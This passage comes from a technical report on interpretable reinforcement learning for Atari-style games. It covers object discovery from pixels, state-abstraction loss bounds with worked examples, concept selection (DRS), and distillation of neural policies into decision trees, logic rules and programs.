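
where S is the cosine similarity of their vectors. If o′ is both the nearest object to o and the most similar one, the two are probably the same object, and λ is a negative number, −β. Otherwise λ is 1. Minimising the loss therefore makes the vectors of the same object more alike over time and those of different objects less alike.

With MOC, the average F-score of SPACE rose from 38% to 85%, and Slot Attention's adjusted Rand index rose from 4% to 95%. After seeing one labelled example of each kind of object, a simple classifier also classified the vectors correctly 65% of the time on average, about 3.5 times as often as with plain SPACE.

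Better detection still did not produce agents that played well. Delfosse and colleagues trained policies on true coordinates from the game's memory, then replaced those coordinates with the model's output without retraining. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agents averaged 20 with true coordinates, −11 with SPACE and MOC, and −21 with SPACE alone, which is no better than random play. In Boxing, the averages were 36, 8.4 and −3.5, in the same order. The researchers note that they did not use any technique to compensate for detection errors.

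MOC also biases the model towards things that move. SPACE had picked out the motionless key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and if the model overlooked the key because it doesn't move, the agent's input would lack something important. The researchers gradually reduce the weight on the motion signal during training, but say that this needs more work.

### Do discovered objects help an agent learn?

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on five tasks. In four of them, the agent moves a red ball around a flat scene with coloured shapes:

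- *Object Goal*: reach the blue square without touching anything else.
- *Object Interaction*: push the blue square into a target area.
- *Object Comparison*: go to the only object that has no duplicate in the scene.
- *Property Comparison*: go to the object whose colour or shape is unique.

In the fifth, a robot finger has to touch a blue cube before any other cube. For the flat tasks, the researchers first trained each object-discovery model on a million random scenes without labels or rewards. The agents then trained on the model's output for 2 million steps. SLATE, the strongest of the models, combines Slot Attention with a more powerful decoder. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent succeeded, averaged over three training runs, for the slot-based agents and several others, including one that received each object's true colour, shape, size and coordinates.

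| Input to the policy | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object properties | 97 | 80 | 97 | 97 |
| Pixels, learned only from reward | 99 | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| One pre-trained vector for the whole image | 67 | 34 | 39 | 39 |
| Pre-trained vectors for fixed patches | 90 | 5 | 22 | 22 |
| SLATE slots | 99 | 79 | 98 | 98 |
| Slot Attention slots | 98 | 0 | 98 | 95 |

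Slots made a large difference where the agent had to compare objects. In those tasks, the pixel agent did no better than choosing at random among the four objects. In the other two tasks, the simpler pixel agent did as well as any other, but it did worse in crowded scenes. When Yoon and colleagues raised the number of objects in Object Goal from four to six, the pixel agent's success rate fell to 75%, while SLATE's was 95%.

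Slot Attention's complete failure in Object Interaction may be due as much to the policy as to the slots. Because the slots come in no fixed order, the policy needs a first layer that can combine them in any order. Yoon and colleagues used a transformer, which compares every slot with every other. With that layer, even the agent given the true object properties succeeded in only 3% of Object Interaction episodes, but it reached 80% with a different one. A larger version of Slot Attention rose from 5% to 27% with another kind of layer. When they gave SLATE's slots to an ordinary network that expects its inputs in a fixed order, success in the comparison tasks fell from 98% to about 23%.

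Agents given the true properties could generalise poorly to new colours. Yoon and colleagues trained agents on blue and green shapes, then tested them on cyan and pink ones. In Object Comparison, the agent with true properties fell from 93% to 18%, and the SLATE agent from 95% to 65%. The true properties stored each colour as an integer, so the policy received cyan as a number that had never appeared in training. A slot derived from the image can still represent a new colour similarly to familiar ones.

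An agent can learn well even when objects are not cleanly separated. In the robot task, SLATE sometimes spread objects over several slots and did not capture the finger accurately, but the agent using it learned faster than one trained from pixels and did about as well as one given the true state. In the flat tasks, the models that separated objects slightly better did not produce better agents. Since all four object-discovery models scored between 91% and 94%, this suggests only that small differences near the top of the scale do not matter.

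### Are slots still needed?

Segmentation models outline the objects in an image, and recent ones can work on images unlike their training images. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them, Segment Anything and HQES, with three slot-based models. The test images showed 11 to 23 scanned objects in front of realistic backgrounds. The best slot-based model scored 71.1% on the adjusted Rand index, compared with 84.7% for Segment Anything and 87.2% for HQES. The gap was wider on a measure of how closely the outlines fit the objects, where the slot-based model scored 29.9%, Segment Anything 69.7% and HQES 63.8%. The slot-based model did worse even though it was the only one of the three trained on images from the same collection.

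The segmentation models learned from large collections of images with outlines already marked, so they are not unsupervised in the way Slot Attention is. This hardly matters to someone building an agent, as long as nobody has to label the agent's own screen. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating a scene into objects is largely a solved problem. They also complain of a "consistent lack of empirical evidence" that object-centric methods let a system learn from less data. Experiments by Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence of this, though mainly for tasks that require comparing objects.

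Choosing the right outline is harder. Rubinstein and colleagues used the outlines to classify images with misleading backgrounds, which works well if the system picks the right object. One of their selection rules used the correct answer so that they could tell a bad choice of object from a bad description of it. They don't propose this rule for practical use, and their experiments involved no agents. The iTRACE system from the previous section used Segment Anything for an agent that plays Skiing, but its code was too slow to use directly in training.

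*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes several newer versions of slots. One of them, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the features of a large pre-trained vision network instead of the pixels, which favours meaningful objects over patches of similar colour. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts how researchers also use slots to predict how each object will move, information that an outline alone doesn't provide.

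### Naming what the model has found

Suppose a slot-based model has perfectly separated the ball and the two paddles in Pong. A person who wants to know where the ball is gets three vectors of, say, 64 numbers each. No vector is labeled as the ball, and none of the numbers is the ball's vertical position. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) notes that slots are not tied to particular types of object and have no explicit parameters for an object's pose.

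One way to recover the names is to train a small extra network, called a probe, to predict a known property from a slot. Yoon and colleagues did this for their four flat tasks. From SLATE's slots, the probes predicted colour correctly 90% to 99% of the time and accounted for 86% to 96% of the variation in position. From Slot Attention's slots in Object Goal, the probes accounted for only 51% of the variation in position, although the agent succeeded in 98% of episodes. The agent only had to get near its target, so it didn't need precise coordinates.

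Probes need labelled examples, so someone still has to do some of the work that object discovery was meant to avoid. As with the concepts in CDE, correcting a probe's prediction doesn't change the agent's action, because the policy still receives the whole slot. To get a concept bottleneck, the designer would have to give the policy the predicted properties instead of the slots.

Locatello and colleagues showed that training with labels from the start can also provide the names. In a second set of experiments, they trained the slots to predict the properties of objects in labelled images. Because the slots have no fixed order, the training procedure had to find the best pairing of slots and labelled objects for each image before calculating the error.

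Moving scenes add another difficulty because Slot Attention starts from new random slots for each image, so the slot that holds the ball in one frame may hold the paddle in the next. In the Pong example at the start of this report, the ball moves from (96, 88) to (100, 90), a velocity of (4, 2). If the slot switches from the ball to the agent's own paddle at (140, 110), the same subtraction gives (44, 22), which is eleven times too fast. Later models address this problem. According to *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, SAVi and SAVi++ use motion and depth to make slots persist from frame to frame, and Slot Contrast trains the slots of the same object in different frames to match.

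An object may also be split between two slots. If a paddle is split, the scene appears to contain four moving objects, and the distance between the paddle's two halves looks like the distance between two separate objects. A policy can learn to cope with such errors, as the robot agent did, but a person reading the list can't tell that two of the entries describe the same paddle.

### From pixels to rules

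SPACE avoids some of these problems because its boxes come with coordinates. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) used SPACE in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* to build the first SCoBots agents that work from pixels throughout. Earlier SCoBots received true object positions.

In the new agents, SPACE, trained with MOC, finds a box and an appearance vector for each object. A clustering algorithm sorts the appearance vectors into classes, and a simple tracker links each box to the nearest one in the previous frame. Fixed formulas then compute relational features such as distances and speeds. A neural network learns to play from these features, and a program called ECLAIRE converts the network into rules such as "if feature 3 is above 5 and feature 8 is at most 2, move up".

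People still contributed a good deal. OCAtari supplied the number of object classes in each game, and its labels on a small set of images named the classes. The researchers limited where moving objects could appear on the screen and discarded boxes outside those limits. They also checked by eye that the background image used to detect motion was right, and set the maximum number of objects in each class. People designed every relational feature, and a "pruned" version of the agent received only the features that people thought relevant to the game.

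The object finder worked best in Boxing and almost as well in Pong, where it often missed the ball. In Skiing, it found and correctly classified only about four out of five objects, and it mistook many trees for the player. Grandien and colleagues trained agents only for Pong and Boxing, because the reward in Skiing comes so late that they considered the game too hard even for deep networks that learn directly from the screen. The table shows the scores for the complete agent's best settings, which were the pruned features in Pong and the full set in Boxing. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

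| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, true objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural network, discovered objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, discovered objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Neural network, screen images | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Human | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| Random play | −20.7 | 0.1 |

In Pong, the neural network with discovered objects did about as well as one that learned from the screen, and far better than the −11 that Delfosse and colleagues reported for SPACE with MOC. This time the policy trained on the detector's output, so it could adapt to the detector's errors, but the tracker, the relational features and the limits on box positions may also have helped. In Boxing, using discovered objects lowered the neural network's score by 28 points. Converting the network into rules lowered the score by only 1.8 points with true objects, but by 13.2 with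 discovered ones.

These results are fragile. Grandien and colleagues trained each agent only once and averaged its score over five games. The Pong score of 14.4 is the best of four settings, and the other three scored between −7.6 and −3.2. The same design scored −7.6 with the full set of relational features, so the complete agent won at Pong only after people had chosen which features to keep. In Boxing, the same kind of pruning lowered the score from 51.8 to 37.8.

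If the detector misses an object, the agent sets every relational feature that depends on it to zero, which also makes the features harder to trust. A distance of zero between ball and paddle can mean either that they are touching or that the detector has lost the ball, and a reader can't tell which from the feature's name.

The last step also didn't make the agent easy to understand. Grandien and colleagues write that their rule set "lacks interpretability", because it contains many rules with long lists of conditions. When rules that recommend different actions apply at the same time, the agent follows the one with the highest confidence. To predict a single paddle move, a person would have to check all the rules and compare the confidence of those that apply.

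## Which features does an agent need?

When Grandien and colleagues gave their Pong agent only the features that people thought relevant, it went from losing to winning, but the same kind of pruning made their Boxing agent worse. Human judgement about which features matter is therefore not always reliable, and researchers have looked for a more exact test in the theory of state abstraction.

A state abstraction is a mapping that treats several states of the environment as one. Every list of features is a state abstraction, because an agent can't tell apart two states with the same feature values and has to choose actions the same way in both. If φ(s) denotes the features of state s, the policy has the form π(φ(s)). The designer needs features that separate states which call for different behaviour, and can leave out the rest.

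A feature can be easy for people to understand but unnecessary for the agent. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of a grid world with ten rows and four columns. The agent can move left, right or up, and earns reward only at the top. Moving up is always best, and the column has no effect on future reward. An agent that receives only its row number therefore has 10 states to learn about instead of 40, without losing any reward.

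### What merged states must have in common

In 2006, Li and colleagues set out five conditions for merging states. As Hanna explains in lecture slides, the strictest, known as bisimulation, requires merged states to have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each group of states. The loosest requires only that merged states have the same best action.

The loosest condition is not always sufficient, as Jong and Stone (2005) show with an example in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. In a slightly simplified version, an agent makes two choices. It first enters either room A for 0 points or room B for 1 point. In room A, both actions earn 3 points. In room B, one action earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. The action that earns 1 point in room B is also a best action in room A, so the agent could behave perfectly without knowing which room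 it is in. It would enter room A and finish with 3 points.

Features that omit the room are enough to express this optimal policy, but Q-learning doesn't find it with them. It assigns a single value to "being in a room", so the first choice appears to be between 0 points and 1 point, with the same future reward either way. The agent takes the point, enters room B and finishes with 2 points.

To prevent this, merged states should have similar values for every action. The abstraction error ε measures how far a set of features falls short of this:

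ε = max |Q*(s, a) − Q*(s′, a)|,

where the maximum runs over all actions a and all pairs of states with φ(s) = φ(s′). Q*(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the example with two rooms, ε is 3, because one of the actions earns 3 points in room A and nothing in room B.

### How much reward a coarse description can cost

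Abel and colleagues proved that an agent which solves the merged problem, and then acts on the solution in the real environment, loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy, whatever state it starts from. The proof has three steps:

1. In the merged problem, each group of states has the average rewards and transitions of its members. Averaging once misstates an action's value by at most ε. The same error can enter again at each later step, discounted by γ each time, so the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).
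2. The agent picks the action with the highest value in the merged problem. That value may be too high by ε/(1 − γ), and the value of the truly best action may be too low by the same amount. A single choice can therefore cost up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted costs divides by 1 − γ once more.

If ε is 0, the agent loses nothing. Otherwise the bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1. It is 200ε for γ = 0.9 and 20,000ε for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is only 0.05 for γ = 0.9.

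### Four states worked by hand

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a loop. The agent can move left, stay or move right. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise.

With γ = 0.9, staying in state 1 or 3 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 2 or 4, the best plan is to move to a neighbour. This earns nothing now and a total of 10 from the next step on, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other action values follow in the same way.

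| State | Q* of left | Q* of stay | Q* of right | Even? | Divisible by 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 | no | no |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | yes | no |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 | no | yes |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | yes | no |

Suppose the agent may have only one yes-or-no concept. The concept "even" merges state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. The merged states have identical rows in the table, so ε is 0. The agent stays when the state is odd and moves when it is even, and its average value over the four starting states is 9.5, the best possible.

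"Divisible by 3" merges states 1, 2 and 4. Their values for "stay" are 10, 8.1 and 8.1, so ε is 1.9. The agent must choose one action for all three states. If it stays, it never earns anything when it starts in state 2 or 4. If it moves right, it gets from state 2 to state 3 in one step and can then stay there, which is worth 9. From state 1 it passes through state 2, for a value of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. From state 4 it passes through states 1 and 2, for a value of 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19. State 3 is still worth 10, so the average value is 9.07. The largest loss is 0.9, in state 1.

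For the same concept, the bound allows a loss of 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, although no policy in this world can lose more than 10. The gap is so wide because the bound has to allow for an agent that makes its worst mistake on every step. In the example, ε comes from the action "stay", which the agent doesn't choose in the merged states. The agent loses 0.9 by making the wrong move in state 1, but two steps later it is in state 3 and never makes another mistake.

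A designer who knows the optimal action values, Q*, can get a tighter bound. Singh and Yee proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that an agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if it acts on estimates that are all within ε of Q*. Averaging Q* over each group produces such estimates. This lowers the bound from 380 to 38, which is still uninformative here.

The square in the denominator reflects losses that can actually occur, at least in a closely related method that gives each group of states a single value. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, showed that with equal weights for all states in a group, this method's worst-case loss grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and constructed decision problems where the loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound. Weighting states by how often the resulting policy visits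 them removes a factor of 2/(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1. However, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find a solution with those weights, and sometimes no such solution exists.

A designer who needs a guarantee for one particular task can also compute a range that is certain to contain the true value. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares several ways of merging states. Two of them produce such a range by tracking the best and worst cases within each group of merged states. With weighted averages, the value of the merged problem can be far above or below the true value, and nothing in the result indicates which.

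In practice, the loss depends heavily on the task. Abel and colleagues merged states with similar action values in five small problems, using γ = 0.95, so their bound was uninformative from ε = 0.025 upwards. In a ten-state chain, the agent lost nothing as ε grew, and in a grid with mines it lost very little. In a version of the taxi task, performance held up until ε was between 0.02 and 0.025, then fell sharply. The researchers explain that the taxi earns its reward only by completing the delivery, so the agent earns nothing once the description omits something essential to that. In a random world with 100 states and many nearly optimal policies, performance declined gradually.

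### Selecting concepts automatically

Raman and colleagues use abstraction error to choose features from a larger list. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts with a bank of K yes-or-no concepts, such as "paddle height above 0", and keeps at most k of them. It needs an ordinary policy, trained without concepts, and a network that estimates action values. For each pair of states, it calculates

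D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where the maximum runs over the actions. It then picks the concepts that minimise

Σ D(s, s′) (1 − Y(s, s′)),

where Y is 1 if at least one chosen concept has different values in the two states, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the total difference in action values that the chosen concepts fail to capture. In the four-state example, "even" leaves a total of 0. "Divisible by 3" leaves 1.9 for states 1 and 2, 1.9 for states 1 and 4, and 0 for states 2 and 4, or 3.8 altogether, so DRS picks "even". A further condition requires the chosen concepts to separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the original policy takes different actions.

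DRS has to evaluate concepts as a set, because the usefulness of each depends on what else the agent receives. Jong and Stone point out that if a designer duplicates an essential feature, each copy looks unnecessary as long as the other is present. The same problem is less obvious in Pong, where the ball's height, the paddle's height and the difference between them can each be calculated from the other two. Testing these features one at a time would make each one look unnecessary.

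Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. Raman and colleagues use a standard optimisation program and make the problem smaller by merging recorded states that have the same values for all K concepts. Their bank for Pong has 228 concepts, which could form 2²²⁸ different descriptions, but only 1,951 occurred in 200,000 steps of play. Selection took less than ten minutes in every environment.

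Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the lowest ε possible with k concepts, but they tested a different version. The proof assumes that ρ is 0 and that DRS separates pairs of states in order, starting with the largest difference. In the experiments, they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the ordering because it lowered performance in CartPole, the pole-balancing task. Without the ordering, DRS minimises the total difference between merged states instead of the largest difference. This may well be the better target, since ε can depend on a single pair of states that the agent rarely visits.

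A second version, DRS-log, allows for mistakes by the concept predictor. If two states differ in a concept and the predictor is right about it in each state with probability δ, the predictions still differ when both are right or both are wrong. This has probability δ² + (1 − δ)², which is about 0.91 for δ = 0.95 and about 0.75 for δ = 0.85. DRS-log therefore favors choosing several concepts that separate the same important states. It assumes that errors are independent and random. If errors can be arbitrary, no selection method can guarantee a low ε, because a few wrong values can make a state look identical to the one it differs from most.

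### How well the selected concepts worked

The researchers tested DRS in CartPole, a grid world with a key and a door, Pong, Boxing and a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent chooses insulin doses. They compared it with three simpler rules for choosing concepts. The first picks concepts at random. The second, the variance rule, prefers concepts that are true about half the time. The third, the greedy rule, ranks each concept by how much more uniform the action values become when the concept splits the states into two groups.

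The table shows how much higher the DRS agents scored than the best alternative when all methods kept a quarter of the bank. In the second column, agents received true concept values from the simulator. In the third, a trained predictor supplied the values, and the researchers then corrected half of them.

| Environment | Gain with perfect concept values | Gain after correcting half of the predicted concepts |
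|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| Key-and-door grid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | none (below the best alternative) | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Insulin dosing | 44% | not tested |

These percentages are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on where each scale starts. The researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 100, and for insulin dosing they set both ends of the scale based on how their own policies performed.

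The concepts selected in the grid world suggest why DRS did better there. DRS kept 11 of the 44 concepts, including on average three of the four that describe which way the agent is facing. An agent needs this information to tell where a step forward will take it, but the variance and greedy rules selected none of these four concepts. DRS dropped every concept for the horizontal position of the key and the door, which a person would probably have kept.

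The poor result in Pong with perfect concept values is harder to explain, because DRS did as well as any method there when a predictor supplied the values. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts it chose make better use of uncertainty. Another possible reason is that the researchers kept the predictors' raw scores "to preserve information" instead of converting them to yes or no. The score for "paddle height above 0" may also indicate how far above 0 the paddle is, in which case the agents with imperfect predictors received more detailed information than those with perfect yes-or-no values.

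An agent needs enough concepts and accurate values for them. In CartPole, agents with only two concepts never scored above 38 out of 100 at any accuracy, and agents whose predictor was 85% accurate never scored above 43 with any number of concepts. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score was 77. The same accuracy was enough for a score of 93 in the grid world, but not for good play in Pong or good insulin dosing. In the grid world, better accuracy mainly made training faster, while more concepts raised the final score.

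To create a need for correction, the researchers cut short the training of both the predictors and the policies in every task except CartPole. They then replaced a random half of the concept values with the true ones, which came from the simulator rather than from people. The gains in the table compare DRS with other methods after this correction, so they include any lead DRS already had. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS agent's own score by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. Well-chosen concepts clearly helped, but much of the 40% lead in CartPole existed before correction. DRS-log sometimes did worse after correction because it had chosen its concepts to suit the predictor's original errors.

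With DRS, a person still has to supply the bank of concepts and decide how many to keep, and even a quarter of the Pong bank is 57 concepts. The method also needs a reasonably good policy before selection begins, although in the grid world a policy trained for only 100,000 steps was good enough.

### Missing velocity and memory

A set of features can describe the present accurately and still leave out what the agent needs to know about the past. In the earlier Pong example, the ball is on course to meet the paddle, so the paddle should stay where it is. If the ball were moving 2 pixels up per step instead of 2 down, it would arrive 40 pixels higher, and the paddle should move up. The current positions are the same in both cases, so an agent that receives only those positions has to respond the same way to both, and more training can't fix this.

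In technical terms, the description lacks the Markov property. A description has this property if also knowing the past would not improve predictions of the next description and reward. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) identifies bisimulation as the kind of abstraction that preserves the property. Merging states in other ways can destroy it, even if the original states had it.

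Raman and colleagues add velocities to the bank in Pong and Boxing to supply the missing information about motion. Velocity is harder to predict from images than position. In CartPole, their predictors were at least 95% accurate for position and angle, but only at least 85% accurate for the velocities.

Other tasks require a longer memory. Two patients may have the same blood glucose, but another dose of insulin could be dangerous only for the one who has just injected some, because injected insulin takes time to act. The features for the insulin task therefore include recent doses and the amount of insulin still active in the body, as well as the current glucose level and its trend. In a game, the features might include which rooms the agent has already searched.

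A designer who can't list everything the agent needs to remember can give the policy a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. But the entries in that summary have no names, so part of the agent's input becomes unreadable again.

Some gaps in the description don't matter. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that an agent can be guaranteed to perform near-optimally even if its description isn't Markov. For instance, a Pong agent that doesn't know the velocity of the opponent's paddle can't predict where that paddle will be next, but this does no harm if the agent's best move depends only on the ball.

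DRS can't detect that the bank is missing a concept the agent needs. Before comparing states, it merges those that agree on every concept in the bank. If the bank has no velocity concepts, DRS merges the two Pong situations above and finds no difference between them. To find the gap, a designer would have to take an agent with fuller input, such as stacked frames, and compare its action values across states that the bank describes identically.

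### Too many features

Adding a feature can never increase ε, because it can only split existing groups. If the bound were the only consideration, a designer should therefore include every feature.

When experience is limited, an agent tends to learn faster from a coarse description, because it sees more examples of each case. Three yes-or-no concepts give at most eight descriptions, so 200,000 steps of play provide an average of 25,000 examples of each. The same number of steps provides an average of about 100 examples of each of the 1,951 descriptions that occurred in Pong. A neural network can reduce the coarse description's advantage by applying what it learns about one description to similar ones, but it usually doesn't remove it. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use statistical tests to decide how fine a description the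 available data can support. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that splits and merges groups of states during learning, based on its estimate of how much performance the current grouping loses.

Surplus features also give the agent more opportunities to learn shortcuts, rules that work in training only because of a coincidental correlation. In Pong, the opponent's paddle tends to follow the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. Choosing features by abstraction error doesn't prevent this. If the ball and the opponent's paddle move together in the recorded games, concepts about either one separate nearly the same pairs of states, which gives DRS little basis for choosing the ball. The DRS concept bank for Pong includes the opponent's position and velocity, so a person who wants to rule out this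 shortcut has to remove those concepts before selection starts.

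## How does a person read and correct a policy built on named features?

An agent with named features is still hard to understand if a neural network turns them into actions, and a written formula can be just as hard to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) includes a Pong policy from a method called INSIGHT. The policy takes the positions of the ball and both paddles over the last four steps, multiplies about twenty of them by separate weights and squares the total. It then combines the result with three similar terms in a weighted sum to score each action. Few readers could tell from this formula what would make the agent choose differently, even though they could calculate its choice by hand.

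Decision trees, logic rules and short programs are easier to follow than neural networks but hard to train directly. A network learns through many tiny changes to its weights, whereas a tiny change to a threshold in a tree usually leaves every action the same. Researchers therefore often train a network first, then copy its behaviour into a readable form, a step called distillation.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

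Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. Each round has four steps:

1. Play several games with the current policy. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. For each state visited, record the action that the network would choose there, and add these records to those from earlier rounds.
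3. Draw a training set from all the records, choosing states more often if a mistake there would cost more.
4. Train a new tree on this set with CART, a standard algorithm. CART tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups.

After the last round, the researchers keep the tree that performs best. For Pong, they ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

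The tree has to play in step 1 for the same reason LICORICE keeps collecting new frames. The tree makes different mistakes from the network and ends up in states the network would have avoided.

The network and the tree can take different inputs. In the Pong experiment, the network chose its actions based on screen images, while the tree received the ball's position and velocity and several measurements of the agent's paddle.

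The weight of a state in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V and Q are the network's value functions and the minimum runs over all actions. It is the difference between following the network and taking the worst possible action first. Suppose the ball has just left the agent's paddle, and the values of moving up, staying and moving down are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59. The weight is 0.01, because the agent has plenty of time to recover from any choice. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.60, −0.50 and −0.90. The weight is then 1.5, so VIPER draws this state 150 times as often.

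Bastani and colleagues use a simple corridor to show why the weights can matter. An agent starts in the middle. A large reward lies just below the second-to-last cell on the left, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right-hand end. The best plan is to walk left and then step down. A policy that always goes left agrees with this plan at every step but one, yet earns nothing because it walks past the reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees at almost every step but collects the smaller reward. Counting mistakes would therefore favour the policy that earns nothing, unless each mistake is weighted by the reward it loses.

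In Pong, the researchers compared VIPER with DAgger, an older method that also collects states from the student's own games but weights them equally. The table shows the number of nodes (counting both tests and final actions) in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Pong score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, raising the score from 20 to 21 made the tree six times as large. A reader who could accept a score of 20 would have a much smaller tree to read.

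Later results on the weights are mixed. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but it adds that better trade-offs between size and performance exist. In Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of the same size played about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest that their network's value estimates, the kind of tests in their trees or their way of limiting size may explain why their result differs from earlier ones. The formula also accounts for only the worst action, so a state can receive a high weight even if the mistake a tree is likely to make there is harmless.

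Distillation can also fail altogether. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the resulting tree performs poorly if a tree can't approximate the network well. Kohler and colleagues' trees failed for this reason to control two simulated walking and hopping robots.

### Logic rules and short programs

A logic rule lists the conditions under which an agent should take an action. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, presented NUDGE, a method that learns such rules. One of their games requires the agent to fetch a key and take it to a door. In simplified notation, one of its rules is

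right ← key(K), not has_key(agent), right_of(K, agent).

In one such rule, the agent should go right if it doesn't have the key and the key is to its right. The variable K stands for any object that is a key, so one rule can cover many objects. A decision tree usually needs a separate test for each object, such as enemy 1 or enemy 2.

NUDGE starts with very general rules and adds one condition at a time, keeping the rules whose actions best match a trained network's. It then learns a weight for each rule from reward. Conditions can be partly true, so "close by" may have a truth value of 0.3. In the setting with the fewest rules, NUDGE used five for the key game and eight for Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys.

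A person who reads the rules without their weights misses part of the policy. When the researchers kept the rules but set every weight to 1, the score in Loot fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play. Some of the meaning also comes from labels such as "right, to key", which the researchers added to make the rules clearer.

Programs can combine tests and calculations more freely. In an early example, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues defined a small programming language for policies. They trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for programs that behaved like it.

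INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, distils a network into a tree and prints it as a Python program. Each test in the tree can use one feature or the difference between two. The table restates a Pong program that scored 15.5, using rescaled coordinates in which x increases to the right and y increases downwards. The variable d is the paddle's y minus the ball's y, so a strongly negative d means the paddle is well above the ball.

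| Paddle and ball | Other conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| d ≤ −0.81 | Ball's x above −0.61 | Down |
| d between −0.81 and −0.59 | Ball's x above −0.61 | Stay |
| d ≤ −0.59 | Ball's x at most −0.61 | Up |
| d > −0.59 | Ball's x at most 0.05; opponent's y at most 0.25 | Down |
| d > −0.59 | Ball's x at most 0.05; opponent's y above 0.25 | Up |
| d > −0.43 | Ball's x above 0.05; ball's x minus ball's y above −0.20 | Up |
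| d > −0.59 | Ball's x above 0.05; previous row doesn't apply | Stay |

The first row is easy to understand because the paddle is well above the ball and moves down toward it. In the third row, the paddle is also above the ball but moves up, away from it. This move may be harmless because the ball is far away on the opponent's side, but the program includes no reason for it. Two rows depend on the opponent's paddle, which raises a question about shortcuts that the next section discusses.

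The sixth row subtracts the ball's vertical coordinate from its horizontal one. A reader can picture the test as a diagonal line across the screen, but the result isn't a distance between two things. INTERPRETER can subtract any feature from any other, and one test in its program for Seaquest, a submarine game, subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between features are easy to understand because they represent quantities such as distance along one axis, which is true of d but not of these two tests.

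A program can also reproduce a person's decisions without using the same reasons. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize into a program. The rule applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program matched the expert's actions exactly, and an agricultural specialist confirmed that the features it relied on made sense. But its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. If nitrogen levels differed from those in the training data, the program might fertilise on a different day from the expert.

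### Why pixels don't work

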